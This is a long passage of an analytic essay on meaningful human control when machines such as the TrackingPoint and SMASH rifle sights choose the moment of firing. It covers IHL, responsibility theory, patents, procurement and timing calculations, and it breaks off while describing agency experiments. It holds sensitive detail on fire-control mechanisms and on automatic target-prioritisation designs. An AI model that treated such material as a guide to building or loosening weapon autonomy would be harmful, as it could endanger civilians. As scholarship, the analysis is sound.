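# Meaningful human control when a machine chooses the moment of action

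## What it means to authorise an action and leave its timing to a machine

A soldier looks through a rifle's electronic sight, marks a target and squeezes the trigger, but the rifle does not fire yet. The barrel drifts a little with the soldier's breathing, and a computer in the sight keeps calculating where a bullet would land. The rifle fires when the predicted point of impact meets the mark, unless the soldier has released the trigger. The soldier chose the target and decided to shoot it, but the computer determined when to fire.

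Machines time people's actions in many other settings. The crew of an air-defence battery switches it to automatic, and software launches the interceptors. A fund manager approves the sale of a million shares, and a program picks the minutes in which to sell them. An office worker approves an email, and an AI agent sends it later. Each of these people has authorised an action without choosing the moment it takes effect, which raises the question of whether they still control it. People who debate autonomous weapons use the term "meaningful human control" for, roughly, the demand that people, and not only machines, govern and answer for an action. They have argued since 2013 about what exactly this demand includes. They mostly discuss machines that pick targets, and tend to treat the timing of the strike as one item on a longer list.

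### The choices inside an action

The soldier who fires chooses what to do, whom or what to do it to, when to do it, and whether to go through with it at all. The neuroscientists Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard proposed a similar model, in which the content of an action, its timing and the decision to perform it are partly independent of one another, in the mind and in the brain. Zapparoli, Seghezzi and Paulesu (2017), in *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, checked the model against 15 brain-imaging studies. They found a gradient along the inner surface of the frontal lobes, with the front end more involved in whether to act. Fifteen studies is not many, and brain scans cannot settle a question about responsibility. Still, if timing is partly separate from the other choices even within one person, then a person can coherently make those other choices and leave the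 timing to a machine.

An *authorisation* is a person's decision to permit a particular action. *Release* is the instant at which the action takes effect and the person who authorised it can no longer prevent it. The *window* is the period after authorisation in which the machine may release the action, and the *release condition* is the test it applies to decide when to do so. *Withdrawal* means cancelling the authorisation before release. The soldier authorises the shot by marking the target and squeezing the trigger, the window stays open while the trigger is held, and letting go withdraws the authorisation. The release condition is a match between the mark and the predicted point of impact. A bullet takes effect and passes beyond recall at practically the same instant, but for a weapon that spends an hour in the air the two moments can be far apart, and governments disagree about which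 one counts.

### Clocks and sensors

The simplest way to leave timing to a machine is to set a clock. Someone who sets a time fuse for noon knows when the charge will go off, but not what the situation will be then, including who will be standing nearby. A sensor instead ties the action to a condition. Someone who lays a mine does not know when it will explode, but does know that something heavy enough will be on top of it when it does.

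It is worth writing this down. Let $x_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ after authorisation, $W$ the length of the window, and $c$ the test, which comes out as 1 when the moment has come and 0 otherwise. Release happens at

$$\tau = \min\{\,t \le W : c(t, x_t) = 1\,\}$$

and if no such $t$ exists, it never happens. For a clock, $c$ depends on $t$ alone. For a sensor it depends on $x_t$, or rather on the small part of $x_t$ that the sensor picks up. Whoever writes $c$ for a sensor has therefore chosen a set of situations, and the action can only happen inside that set. What looked like a choice of *when* is now also a choice of *in which circumstances*. It is partly a choice of *whether*, too, since the test may come out as 0 for the whole window. And where the authorisation leaves the object open, as with the mine, it is a choice of *to whom*.

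The sight's test compares a mark with a predicted point of impact, but it doesn't check whether the person under the mark has just put his hands up. A soldier with an ordinary trigger can see that at the last moment and not shoot, whereas a soldier with this sight has to notice it and let go of the trigger before the gun fires. The test was also written by an engineer rather than the soldier, probably years earlier and for a great many shots at once.

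### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's own doctrine was less firm. A 2011 note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and as entirely legal so long as the system weighed the legal principles properly. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, criticised this inconsistency. It argued that human control has to mean more than setting parameters, because nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set none. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, about why the system proposes a given object, and about the weapon's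 effects there. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36's paper already dealt with timing, though under other names. Ships carry guns that shoot down missiles automatically, and some munitions fire when a sensor detects a vehicle. Article 36 summarised the case for their lawful use as resting on the operator's understanding of the sensor and control over where and for how long it operates. In the terms used here, the operator has to understand the release condition and control the window. British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set either. Article 36 also argued that one attack may include several objects, but that control stops being meaningful once a system carries out multiple attacks that each require fresh and timely thought.

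Two years later Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them. With the rifle sight the order is reversed, and the person presses first and then waits for the computer. By 2024 the organisation had included timing in its account of what an autonomous weapon is. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), on a draft under negotiation in Geneva, says the key feature is that, after the human decision, sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of the strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which the comments quote, likewise stresses that the user does not choose or even know the precise timing.

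The rifle sight fits such descriptions badly. Its user knows the target and roughly the place, but not the exact moment of firing. The sight also seems to fall outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon system* (2023) quotes that definition, which covers weapons that can both "select and engage targets" without further input once someone has activated them. So a weapon can leave only the timing to a machine and hardly count as autonomous.

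The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it was vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with putting human control at the centre of the discussion, and they count "constructive ambiguity" among the reasons governments took to the phrase. Governments agree only that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complain that lawmakers and designers have no detailed theory of what the phrase means, and so cannot derive rules or specifications from it. Miller (2025) still finds two readings in it, control that is effective and control that a responsible person exercises rightly. A soldier who has mastered a weapon's sight and uses it to shoot a prisoner has control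 only on the first reading. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, lists the usual elements, including an informed decision, a predictable system and the potential for timely intervention, but finds it unclear what they mean once systems make more of the decisions.

### Loops and laws

An older vocabulary classifies weapons by the human's position relative to a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a person's command. Human Rights Watch defines a weapon with a human on the loop as a robot that selects targets and uses force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop does so without any human input, and Human Rights Watch puts weapons with very weak supervision in the same class.

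Timing complicates this classification because a single shot can pass through all three positions. The soldier is in the loop while marking the target, on the loop while letting go would still stop the shot, and out of the loop for the last fraction of a second, when the soldier could not let go fast enough to stop it.

Much of the demand for control comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The principle of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible care to spare civilians, including calling off an attack if the facts turn out to differ from what they believed. Whether an attack satisfies these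 rules can change within minutes. The street outside a barracks may be empty at six in the morning and full of schoolchildren at eight, so a person who lets a machine choose the timing may be giving up control over part of what makes the attack lawful.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to supply the missing theory. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold a person responsible for an act if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who stays indoors while somebody outside needs rescuing fails the first requirement, because he sees the reason to go out but his phobia stops him from acting on it. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which its users act, and they apply both requirements to the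 people and the weapon together.

Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They adapt their test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and apply it to hypothetical cases. The system would have to register children if they were at the target, register none if there were none, and behave differently if the people behind it had different reasons. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier they discuss told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without fail, but it relied on the snow in the background. Similarly, a release condition can be met at the right moment in every trial and still measure something other than the reason for the action.

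*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The model is the drunk driver, who may be incapable at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Even if they all mean well, nobody has control on this account, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

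Neither condition requires a human decision close to the moment of the strike, and scholars disagree about whether control requires one. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda has argued that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough, even if no operator takes part in the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, since control in the morally relevant sense can be exercised at a distance in space and time. In practice they are closer to the critics, because they doubt that existing weapons can follow the relevant facts of a battlefield, or that commanders understand such weapons well enough to take responsibility for what the weapons do.

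A running time fuse fails the tracking condition, because no change in the world or in anyone's reasons alters when it goes off. It easily meets the tracing condition, because the person who set it remains responsible, just as someone who decides by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. Yet a delay of half a second troubles nobody, and a delay of a week should. The most likely explanation is that reasons seldom change in half a second. If so, a short window can substitute for a release condition that responds to changing reasons. The longer the window, the more control depends on such a condition or on a person who can withdraw the authorisation.

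Passing both tests does not make an action good. The reasons that a system tracks may belong to its designers or to legislators instead of its operator, and they may be bad reasons. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, for example, passes both tests. This result is uncomfortable but probably right, since it leaves the commander fully to blame. It also helps people apply the idea in other fields. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, observes that people now use the term in many contexts besides weapons.

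### More control for some weapons than for others

Amoroso and Tamburrini give up on a single standard. They want humans to keep certain roles: to act as a fail-safe when a weapon goes wrong, to remain liable to prosecution for crimes committed with it, and to be the moral agents who take decisions over life and property. How much control that requires depends, they argue, on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They order the possibilities in five levels, slightly modified from a scheme by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

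1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set beforehand, with no further human part.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make levels 1 and 2 the default and rule out level 5. Levels 3 and 4 need an international agreement covering the particular weapon and use. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only shoots down incoming shells, and level 3 for a planned strike on a known target, where the operator has only to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They also count an attack as level 1 if its limits of space and time are so tight that the targeting decision still plainly belongs to a person. Their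 example is a salvo fired at one particular line of tanks, in which the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank twice. A missile that searches a designated area for something to hit does not qualify.

The levels are ordered by who selects the target, so the rifle sight is at level 1, along with an ordinary rifle. This seems about right for a delay of a second. It seems less right for a weapon that a person assigns to a particular building and that then waits six hours for the right moment to strike, though on a strict reading that is also level 1. The scheme does treat loitering, or waiting in the air for a target, as a reason for stricter control, but it has no separate scale for time. Amoroso and Tamburrini also warn against relying on the veto at level 4, since people whose only job is to override a machine are especially prone to trust it too much.

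### Intending in advance and intending now

*The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) distinguishes three levels of intention, which offer another way to describe what the person has handed over. In forming a distal intention, an agent settles on a goal and a plan, perhaps long beforehand, and leaves many details open because they do not yet know the situation. In forming a proximal intention, which is the intention to start acting now, the agent fits the plan to the scene in front of them, and this includes choosing the moment. Motor intentions then govern the movement itself, largely outside awareness. In one experiment Pacherie describes, people pointed at a target and were told to stop if it changed colour. When it changed colour and jumped at the same time, fast corrections carried their hands to the new position, within about 200 to 290 milliseconds, when they should have stopped.

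Someone who approves an action and leaves its timing to a machine has a distal intention, and the length of the window in which the machine may act determines which lower level of intention it replaces. With the rifle sight, the window may last about a second. The soldier sees the scene and means to shoot now, and the computer takes over something close to the fine control of a movement, which people hardly exercise consciously anyway. When the window lasts hours, the machine takes the place of the proximal intention, and nobody looks at the situation and concludes that it is time to act. Pacherie remarks that a distal intention always involves some faith, an implicit trust in one's own ability to adjust the plan when the time comes, but here the agent has to place that trust in a release condition.

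People sometimes decide on an action in advance and let a cue determine when they do it. Psychologists call a plan of the form "if I meet this cue, I will do that" an implementation intention. Such plans make people more likely to reach their goals because the cue sets off the behaviour automatically. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) point out in *Intentions* that the cue may also trigger the action when something the planner never thought of makes it unwise. A sensor-triggered weapon can go wrong in almost the same way, but a person following their own plan is at least present when the cue appears and may catch the mistake.

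In Pacherie's model, the distal intention also continues to guide the action after it has begun. It keeps the action in line with the agent's reasons and lets the agent stop if side effects appear. When a machine controls the timing, the agent can exercise this oversight only by withdrawing authorisation, and only if they are watching and react quickly enough.

### Five questions

Put to each case, from rifles to AI agents, these questions should show where control remains and where it has gone.

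1. Who fixed the target or object? If the machine did, its choice of moment may also be a choice of victim.
2. How long is the window? In a second, little can change. In a day, the reasons for the authorisation can lapse altogether.
3. Does the release condition respond to those reasons, or only to something that usually goes along with them?
4. Can the person withdraw in time? This takes a working means of cancelling, and also some sign that cancelling has become necessary.
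5. What does the person know at release? The soldier with a finger on the trigger is still looking at the target. The fund manager may be asleep.

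## Rifle sights that hold the shot until it will hit

Rifle shots at long range often miss because the shooter cannot hold the barrel still. Buol's *TrackingPoint* describes tests sponsored by the US Special Operations Command in which snipers had a 3% chance of hitting a human silhouette at 1,000 yards with the first shot. Their aim wandered three times as much as that of competition shooters. A machine can help by moving the barrel or by timing the shot. AIMLOCK, an experimental mount described in the U.S. Army's *Automatic targeting system sets sights on improving hit probability*, takes over the aiming by using motors to keep the weapon on the target, but the soldier still chooses when to pull the trigger. The other kind of system leaves the shooter to hold the rifle and delays the shot until the barrel points the right way. TrackingPoint in Texas and Smart Shooter in Israel have sold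 systems of this second kind.

### TrackingPoint's guided trigger

TrackingPoint delivered its first rifles on 15 May 2013, one of them to a serving Navy SEAL, according to Laser Focus World's *Computer-aided rifle with optical systems aboard begins shipping* (2013). To "tag" a spot, the shooter puts the aiming mark on it in the scope's video display and presses a button beside the trigger guard. A laser measures the distance, and a computer works out where the barrel must point, allowing for temperature, air pressure, slope and the tilt of the rifle. The shooter must estimate the wind and enter it by hand. Image-recognition software keeps the tag in place even if the target moves at up to 15 miles an hour, according to the gun magazine Recoil.

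Next the shooter squeezes the trigger, holds it, and steers the aiming mark back towards the tag. The computer updates its solution 54 times a second. The rifle fires when the mark and tag meet, provided the shooter is still holding the trigger. A second press of the button removes the tag.

*Precision Guided Firearm Including an Optical Scope* (Lupher, Kwan and colleagues, 2014), a patent application for the system, defines when the aim and the tag "meet". The user sets a circle of tolerance around the tag, by default one minute of angle, or about ten inches at 1,000 yards. In one version, the computer waits after the aim enters this circle. It tracks the aim from one video frame to the next, predicts a few hundredths of a second ahead when the shooter's tremor will bring the aim closest to the tag, and fires just as the aim is about to drift away again. The camera takes 30 or 60 frames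 a second, so motion sensors fill the gaps between frames. The prediction can also allow for the mechanical delay in the trigger.

### Blocked trigger or automatic release

Accounts of the rifle differ on what it does. Popular Science's *‘Intelligent’ Rifle Lets You Pre-Tag Your Target, Then Fire When Ready* describes a scope that won't let the gun fire until it is lined up with the target, and compares this to a double-check on the trigger pull. *Precision-Guided Firearm (PGF) System*, a 2013 product notice, describes a trigger that gets heavier to resist a badly aimed shot. Modern Firearms' *Tracking Point* calls the human input only "a general permission" and says the computer calculates the actual moment of firing.

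The trigger's internal parts explain most of the disagreement. In a rifle of this kind, a spring drives a hammer into the firing pin, and a catch called the sear holds the hammer back. In *Trigger assembly of a precision guided firearm*, a later TrackingPoint patent, Patterson, Delz and colleagues (2018) put a second spring between the trigger and the sear, and a small lever in the sear's way. When the shooter pulls the trigger, the second spring takes up the force while the lever keeps the sear from moving. When the scope sends its signal, electromagnets swing the lever aside, the loaded spring pushes the sear, and the hammer falls. The trigger is therefore blocked until the moment the computer chooses, and then the release is automatic, using force the shooter has already supplied. A trigger that changes weight would feel different but have the same effect, since a shooter who keeps pressing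 will fire the gun once the resistance drops.

Control depends more on the order of events than on the hardware, because a shooter can use the same rifle in two ways. The shooter can line up the mark and then squeeze the trigger, as the product notice suggests, in which case the shooter chooses the moment and the machine only checks it. The shooter can also hold the trigger back and then move the rifle towards the tag, as Recoil describes. The lever then moves last, and the machine does the timing.

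The shooter can also take back full control of the timing. Patterson and colleagues include an unimpeded mode in which the lever stays out of the way and the rifle fires normally. Permanent magnets hold the lever in position without power, so a failing battery is less likely to move it.

By 2017, new software let the shooter tag a target by pulling the trigger, according to DSIAC's *TrackingPoint’s New 300BLK and Para-rescue DMR SR-25 Rifles* (2017). Originally, the shooter tagged a spot, looked at the tag, and then consented to the shot. With the update, the shooter tags the target and consents to the shot in one trigger pull, so a badly placed tag is harder to catch before the rifle fires.

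### SMASH

Smart Shooter's SMASH is a sight that fits on a soldier's existing rifle. According to *AUSA 2023* (Wasserbly, 2023), software finds a possible target and draws a box around it, the soldier presses a switch on the front of the weapon to lock on, and the rifle then fires only when the sight is lined up for a hit. If the target is moving, the soldier has to aim ahead of it.

Sources describe Smart Shooter's SMASH sight in the same two ways as TrackingPoint's trigger. A British soldier told Fiorenza, in *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system*, that the sight releases the trigger only if an optimum shot is possible. Fox News, citing another outlet, says the sight decides "the perfect time to fire". The company's brochure, *SMASH 2000 PLUS* (2022), lists both a "Fire Block Mechanism", housed in a replacement grip, and a "synchronized shot". *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method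 of operating the firearm* (Ehrlich, 2018), the company co-founder's patent, describes an actuator that enables or disables firing while the trigger is pressed, so enabling the shot amounts to firing it.

Ehrlich's release condition is more elaborate than TrackingPoint's circle. The computer draws a tolerance area on the target, which it can shape to the target's outline and resize for range, speed and the shaking of the barrel. The area is half the size of the target at 50%, and at 150% the sight allows shots at an area larger than the target. The area can shrink if other things, perhaps civilians, are moving nearby. It can also change if the sight detects enemy fire, so that the soldier can shoot back sooner. The sight has separate settings for snipers, for charging and for covering fire.

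The sights that soldiers carry may do much less than the inventor describes in the patent, but the patent's list shows how much judgement can go into a release condition. Someone has to decide how close to a bystander is too close, and a soldier has to know which setting is active to fully understand what they have authorised.

Ehrlich also provides ways to bypass the computer. A harder or quicker pull of the trigger can fire the rifle at once, and one version lifts the restriction for any target at short range.

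### Buyers and results

Armies want SMASH mainly for shooting down small drones, although the brochure also lists ground targets out to 300 m. An American office for countering drones approved it in 2020, and by October 2023 the company said it had sold hundreds in the US. Orders grew in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Smart Shooter wins $5.8 million contract with US Marine Corps* reports contracts worth $5.8 million with the Marine Corps, $10.7 million with the Army and $1.8 million with the Navy. A joint task force bought 210 of the sights to protect American bases. On 30 September the company announced a three-year agreement with the same task force, worth up to $150 million, but Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) notes that the agreement doesn't commit the US to buying any particular quantity. The company says the US military already uses thousands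 of its sights.

The British Army ordered 500 of the sights and began issuing them to 16 Air Assault Brigade, one to a platoon. Israel and Germany also use the system, and Australia chose it for evaluation. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract* reports that a European NATO country, which Smart Shooter did not name, signed a contract for a first batch in late November 2026.

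The published hit rates come from the maker, Smart Shooter. Its brochure reports that both trainees and experienced shooters, standing without support, hit moving targets at 100 m with 80% of their first rounds, compared with 20% at best using an ordinary red-dot sight. It does not give the number of shooters or shots. Egozi's *SmartShooter Further Expands AI-Powered Fire-Control Systems for Frontline Counter-Drone Operations* repeats a claim that the system can raise hit probability "by up to 95%" against small drones at 200 m, which could mean that nearly every shot hits or only that the previous hit rate nearly doubles. Robitzki's *US Army Considering Rifle That Only Fires When Hit Is Guaranteed* repeats an employee's statement to the news site Military.com that the weapon fires only on "a guaranteed hit", although the brochure's figures imply that one first round in five misses a moving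 target at 100 m.

Independent evidence is thinner. British and American soldiers tried SMASH in joint exercises, and Calibre Defence's *DSEI UK 2025* (2025) gives the main lesson as the need for layered defence, since there is no "silver bullet" against drones. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the American task force, said in Unmanned Airspace's *Smart Shooter, AeroVironment win JIATF-401 C-UAS contracts* that the purchase that included the 210 sights "does not solve that problem" but is a step in the right direction. Neither statement includes a count of hits, and even a good count would measure only how reliably the sight's shots hit, not whether they should have been fired.

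### How long the computer waits

The length of the window depends on the target and on how steady the shooter's hands are. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that come from neither company, that a drone 0.3 m wide crosses in front of a soldier at 15 m/s, 200 m away. The bullet takes 0.25 s to reach that distance, and the drone flies 3.75 m in that time, so the rifle has to point more than twelve drone-widths ahead. From the soldier's position, half the drone's width spans 0.15/200 radians, or 0.75 milliradians.

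Suppose the soldier's aim wanders around the correct point with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 milliradians on each axis. The chance that it lies within a distance $r$ of that point at a random instant is

$$p = 1 - e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2} = 1 - e^{-0.75^2/18} \approx 0.031$$

If the sight gets ten independent chances a second, it needs about 32 on average, which takes about 3.2 s. Half of all waits end within 2.2 s, but about one in 23 lasts more than 10 s. In 3.2 s, a bystander walking at 1.5 m/s covers nearly 5 m, enough to come out from behind a wall into the line of fire.

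Real soldiers steer towards the mark instead of wandering around it, and a barrel moves smoothly, so neighbouring instants are not independent. The example therefore gives an order of magnitude at best, but it shows what the window is sensitive to. The last column below gives the chance that the rifle fires before the soldier can notice a change and let go, assuming this takes 0.3 s.

| Illustrative target, $\sigma$ = 3 milliradians | Chance per instant | Mean wait | Rifle fires before the finger opens |
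|---|---|---|---|
| Person 0.5 m wide at 100 m | 29% | 0.3 s | 65% |
| Drone 0.3 m wide at 200 m | 3.1% | 3.2 s | 9% |
| Same drone, tolerance half as wide | 0.8% | 13 s | 2% |
| 10 cm of a head visible at 100 m | 1.4% | 7 s | 4% |

A steadier shooter shortens all of these waits. With a standard deviation of 1 milliradian, the wait for the drone falls to 0.4 s. A stricter tolerance lengthens the waits, so Ehrlich's idea of shrinking the area when civilians are near involves a trade-off. The smaller area makes a stray bullet less likely but gives the civilians more time to move before the shot.

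### Holding the trigger as consent

Smart Shooter maintains that the decision to fire remains with the operator, and there is a fair case for this. The soldier picks the target and chooses to shoot it. The soldier's consent lasts only while they press the trigger, so they can cancel the shot by letting go, and dropping the rifle also cancels it. An ordinary trigger doesn't allow this, because the rifle fires as soon as the sear releases.

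The case against counting this as meaningful human control starts with the release condition, which tests whether the shot will hit but not whether it is still justified. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the sight tracks one of the soldier's reasons closely but does not track most of the others. Holding the trigger is also a weak form of decision. It shows that the soldier has not called off the shot, but the soldier may have stopped thinking about whether to fire.

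A rough calculation suggests when each argument should win. Suppose something that would make the shot wrong happens about once a minute. A soldier with an ordinary rifle who needs 0.3 s to react will fire wrongly about 0.5% of the time, because a change in the last 0.3 s comes too late to stop the shot. A soldier with the sight who watches closely while waiting for the drone does no worse, because earlier changes leave time to let go of the trigger. But a soldier who has stopped watching fires wrongly about 5% of the time, because any change during the wait goes unnoticed.

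So letting the sight time the shot takes almost no control away from an attentive shooter, but an inattentive one loses more as the window gets longer. How much control is lost in practice depends on whether someone busy steering a mark onto a dot also watches for reasons to stop.

Here the two products differ. TrackingPoint's scope magnifies at least six times and up to 35 times on some models, and Snow, in *TrackingPoint Field Test*, found its video image less crisp than a view through glass. The shooter sees the tagged spot very well and its surroundings hardly at all. SMASH doesn't magnify, and Smart Shooter advertises that soldiers can use it with both eyes open. For noticing a bystander, that is probably worth more than any refinement of the trigger. TrackingPoint can stream the shooter's view to a tablet, so that a companion can check the target, but the companion then has to speak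 and the shooter has to react. (Whether shooters *feel* that such a shot is their own is a separate question, and one for experiments.)

Snow's hunt in Texas also showed the limits of predicting a hit. He shot a nilgai, a large antelope, at 486 yards. The rifle worked as designed, but the bullet landed a couple of inches to the right because he had entered too low a wind speed, which the computer used to predict where it would land. Snow adds that a bullet from the .300 rifle takes more than a second to travel 800 yards, and the animal can move in that time. After the bullet leaves the rifle, nobody can call it back, and the computer's prediction no longer helps.

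### The hostage claim

Smart Shooter recommends the sight for the hardest case a police marksman faces, a gunman hiding behind a hostage. The company promises that once the shooter "commits and pulls the trigger", the rifle will fire only when the computer makes "the split-second decision on the optimum moment".

Part of this is persuasive. The shooter's worst fear is that a tremor will send the bullet into the hostage, and a sight that blocks the shot during a tremor addresses that fear. Ehrlich goes further and imagines loading photographs of faces in advance so that the system can distinguish the kidnapper from the captives.

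But "optimum" here means the best geometry. The best moment for a rescue may be when the gunman looks away or when officers have reached the door, and there may be no good moment if he is about to give up. These circumstances change quickly, and the last row of the table suggests that the wait is long in such situations. With 10 cm of the gunman's head showing and an unsteady hold, the computer would wait about 7 s on average, though a trained marksman with a good rest might reduce that to about 1 s. The bullet's flight adds more uncertainty, because at 100 m it lasts roughly an eighth of a second, in which a head moving at half a metre per second travels 6 cm. The software can extrapolate a steady movement but not a sudden turn.

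The claim therefore holds only when someone in charge has already decided that the gunman must be shot at the first clear opportunity, and all that remains is to wait until the rifle is lined up to hit him. If the decision still depends on what the gunman does next, a marksman who has already pulled the trigger has committed too early and must keep looking for reasons to cancel the shot, whereas an ordinary trigger lets the marksman wait for a reason to shoot before pulling it.

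Ehrlich also proposes linking several snipers, so that the system authorises fire only when it predicts that all of them will hit. If each of four steady marksmen is on target half the time, all four are on target together about 6% of the time. At ten chances a second, one marksman alone would wait 0.2 s on average, and the four together would wait 1.6 s. When each marksman can fire also depends on the other three, whose hands that marksman cannot see.

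### When the moment picks the target

In 2026, according to Egozi, Smart Shooter's head of research and development, Sharone Aloni, described a further step in which the company's AI helps soldiers by "automatically prioritizing and engaging the most critical threat at the moment of firing". Egozi writes in the same article that the shooter designates the target. Both statements can be true, depending on what "prioritizing" involves.

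The sight might rank the objects in view and highlight the most dangerous, leaving the soldier to lock on. This is advice, and it corresponds to the second of Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels. The sight might instead lock on by itself and let the soldier change the target before squeezing the trigger. Or it might choose whom to shoot after the soldier has squeezed the trigger.

The notation from the opening section makes the boundary fairly exact. Let $A$ be the set of objects that the soldier's authorisation covers, and let $\tau_a$ be the first instant at which the sight would release a shot at object $a$. If the sight takes the first hit it can get, it fires at

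$$\tau = \min_{a \in A} \tau_a$$

and the victim is whichever $a$ gives the minimum. When $A$ has one member, the machine chooses only the time. When $A$ has two or more, the calculation that chooses the time chooses the target as well. A priority rule replaces "whichever comes first" with "whichever scores highest", but the choice still doesn't return to the soldier.

Patents from both companies include designs in which $A$ has more than one member. Patterson and colleagues mention a trigger that can fire at several pre-selected targets without a new pull for each. The shooter has approved every target and leaves only the order open. In Ehrlich's "non-lock on mode", the shooter doesn't approve each target. A charging soldier holds the trigger, and the sight allows fire at whatever looks "serious" or "suspicious" because it moves, gives off heat or shows a muzzle flash. In another version,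 the sight locks on to the nearest potential target after each shot.

Ehrlich's example ranking puts a nearby moving target above a distant moving one, and both above a stationary one. This is sensible against a swarm of drones, where shooting the wrong drone first rarely wrongs anybody. It could be terrible among people, because a civilian running for cover would outrank a soldier lying in wait.

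A sight that ranks targets after the soldier squeezes the trigger also comes much closer to the American definition of an autonomous weapon, and to the treaty wording under negotiation in Geneva. It does so even though the rifle would look the same from outside and the soldier would still be holding the trigger.

### When nobody is behind the rifle

Smart Shooter also sells SMASH for weapons that no soldier holds. Egozi's *AI-Powered SMASH 3000 Fire Control System Selected for Australian Army Counter-Drone Evaluation* describes versions for remote operation and for unmanned ground vehicles, and remote stations at checkpoints that can pair the tracking software with non-lethal munitions for crowd control. The new NATO customer's contract includes an option on the SMASH HOPPER, a light remote weapon station. Ehrlich's patent had already described such a use, in which an operator locks on to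 the target through a video link and a robot fires if the shot will hit.

The release condition can stay the same, but the operator's position is worse. The operator watches through a camera instead of being there, and so may not hear a shout or notice a door opening off to the side. The link also adds delay. If the picture arrives 0.2 s late and the order to cancel takes another 0.2 s, the attentive operator in the drone example fires wrongly about 1% of the time instead of 0.5%. That increase is modest for a drone but more serious at a checkpoint, where many people move around close to the target.

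Much also depends on the control that replaces the trigger. If the operator has to hold it down, and the weapon goes safe when the signal drops, consent still works as it does on the rifle. If one click authorises the shot until another click cancels it, the authorisation can remain in force after the operator stops paying attention or the link fails.

Ehrlich also describes an arrangement in which a remote operator locks on to a target through the sight's camera and the soldier holding the rifle shoots at it. A commander can send an order to stop firing, though preferably the soldier can override it. A single shot is thus divided among several people and a computer. The remote operator knows why this person is the target, but the soldier, who holds the trigger and can release it at any time, may not. The soldier can meet the tracing condition only by asking the operator for the reason before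 squeezing the trigger.

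## Experiments and games in which a machine times a person's action

A soldier whose sight releases the shot may feel that they fired it, or that the rifle went off by itself. Psychologists call the experience of having caused an action and its effect the *sense of agency*. They have mostly studied it with buttons, tones and simulated aircraft, but in a few experiments a machine controls when an intended movement happens, as the sight does. Players of shooting games argue about the same thing, and one games company has had to write a rule about it.

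### Ratings and intentional binding

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it. A typical scale runs from 1, "I did not do it", to 7, "I did it". But *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out that people may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and that being asked may change the feeling.

In 2002 Patrick Haggard, co-author of the model that separates what, when and whether, and two colleagues published an indirect method of measuring agency. A person watches a fast clock hand and presses a button when they choose, and a tone follows a fraction of a second later. They then report where the hand stood when they pressed, or when they heard the tone. People place the press later, and the tone earlier, than they do when either happens alone. The two events therefore seem closer together, an effect Haggard's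 group named *intentional binding*. As *Beyond the "urge to move"* recounts, the effect did not appear when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, so many researchers treat it as a sign of agency that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

In a quicker version, there is no clock, and participants estimate how long the gap between the action and its effect lasted. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) point out in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* that an estimate of the whole gap cannot show whether the perceived time of the action shifted, or that of the effect, or both.

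### A flight task with four levels of automation

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) sat 13 people with no particular flying skill in front of a simulated aircraft. When another plane appeared on the route, a new heading had to be chosen, entered with a scroll wheel, and engaged by pressing a button. A message reported success or failure 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later. In the first of four settings, the participant did all three steps. Software chose the heading in the second, chose and entered it in the third, and did everything in the fourth while the participant watched. Each person had nine trials per setting. They estimated the delay after every trial, and after each block rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

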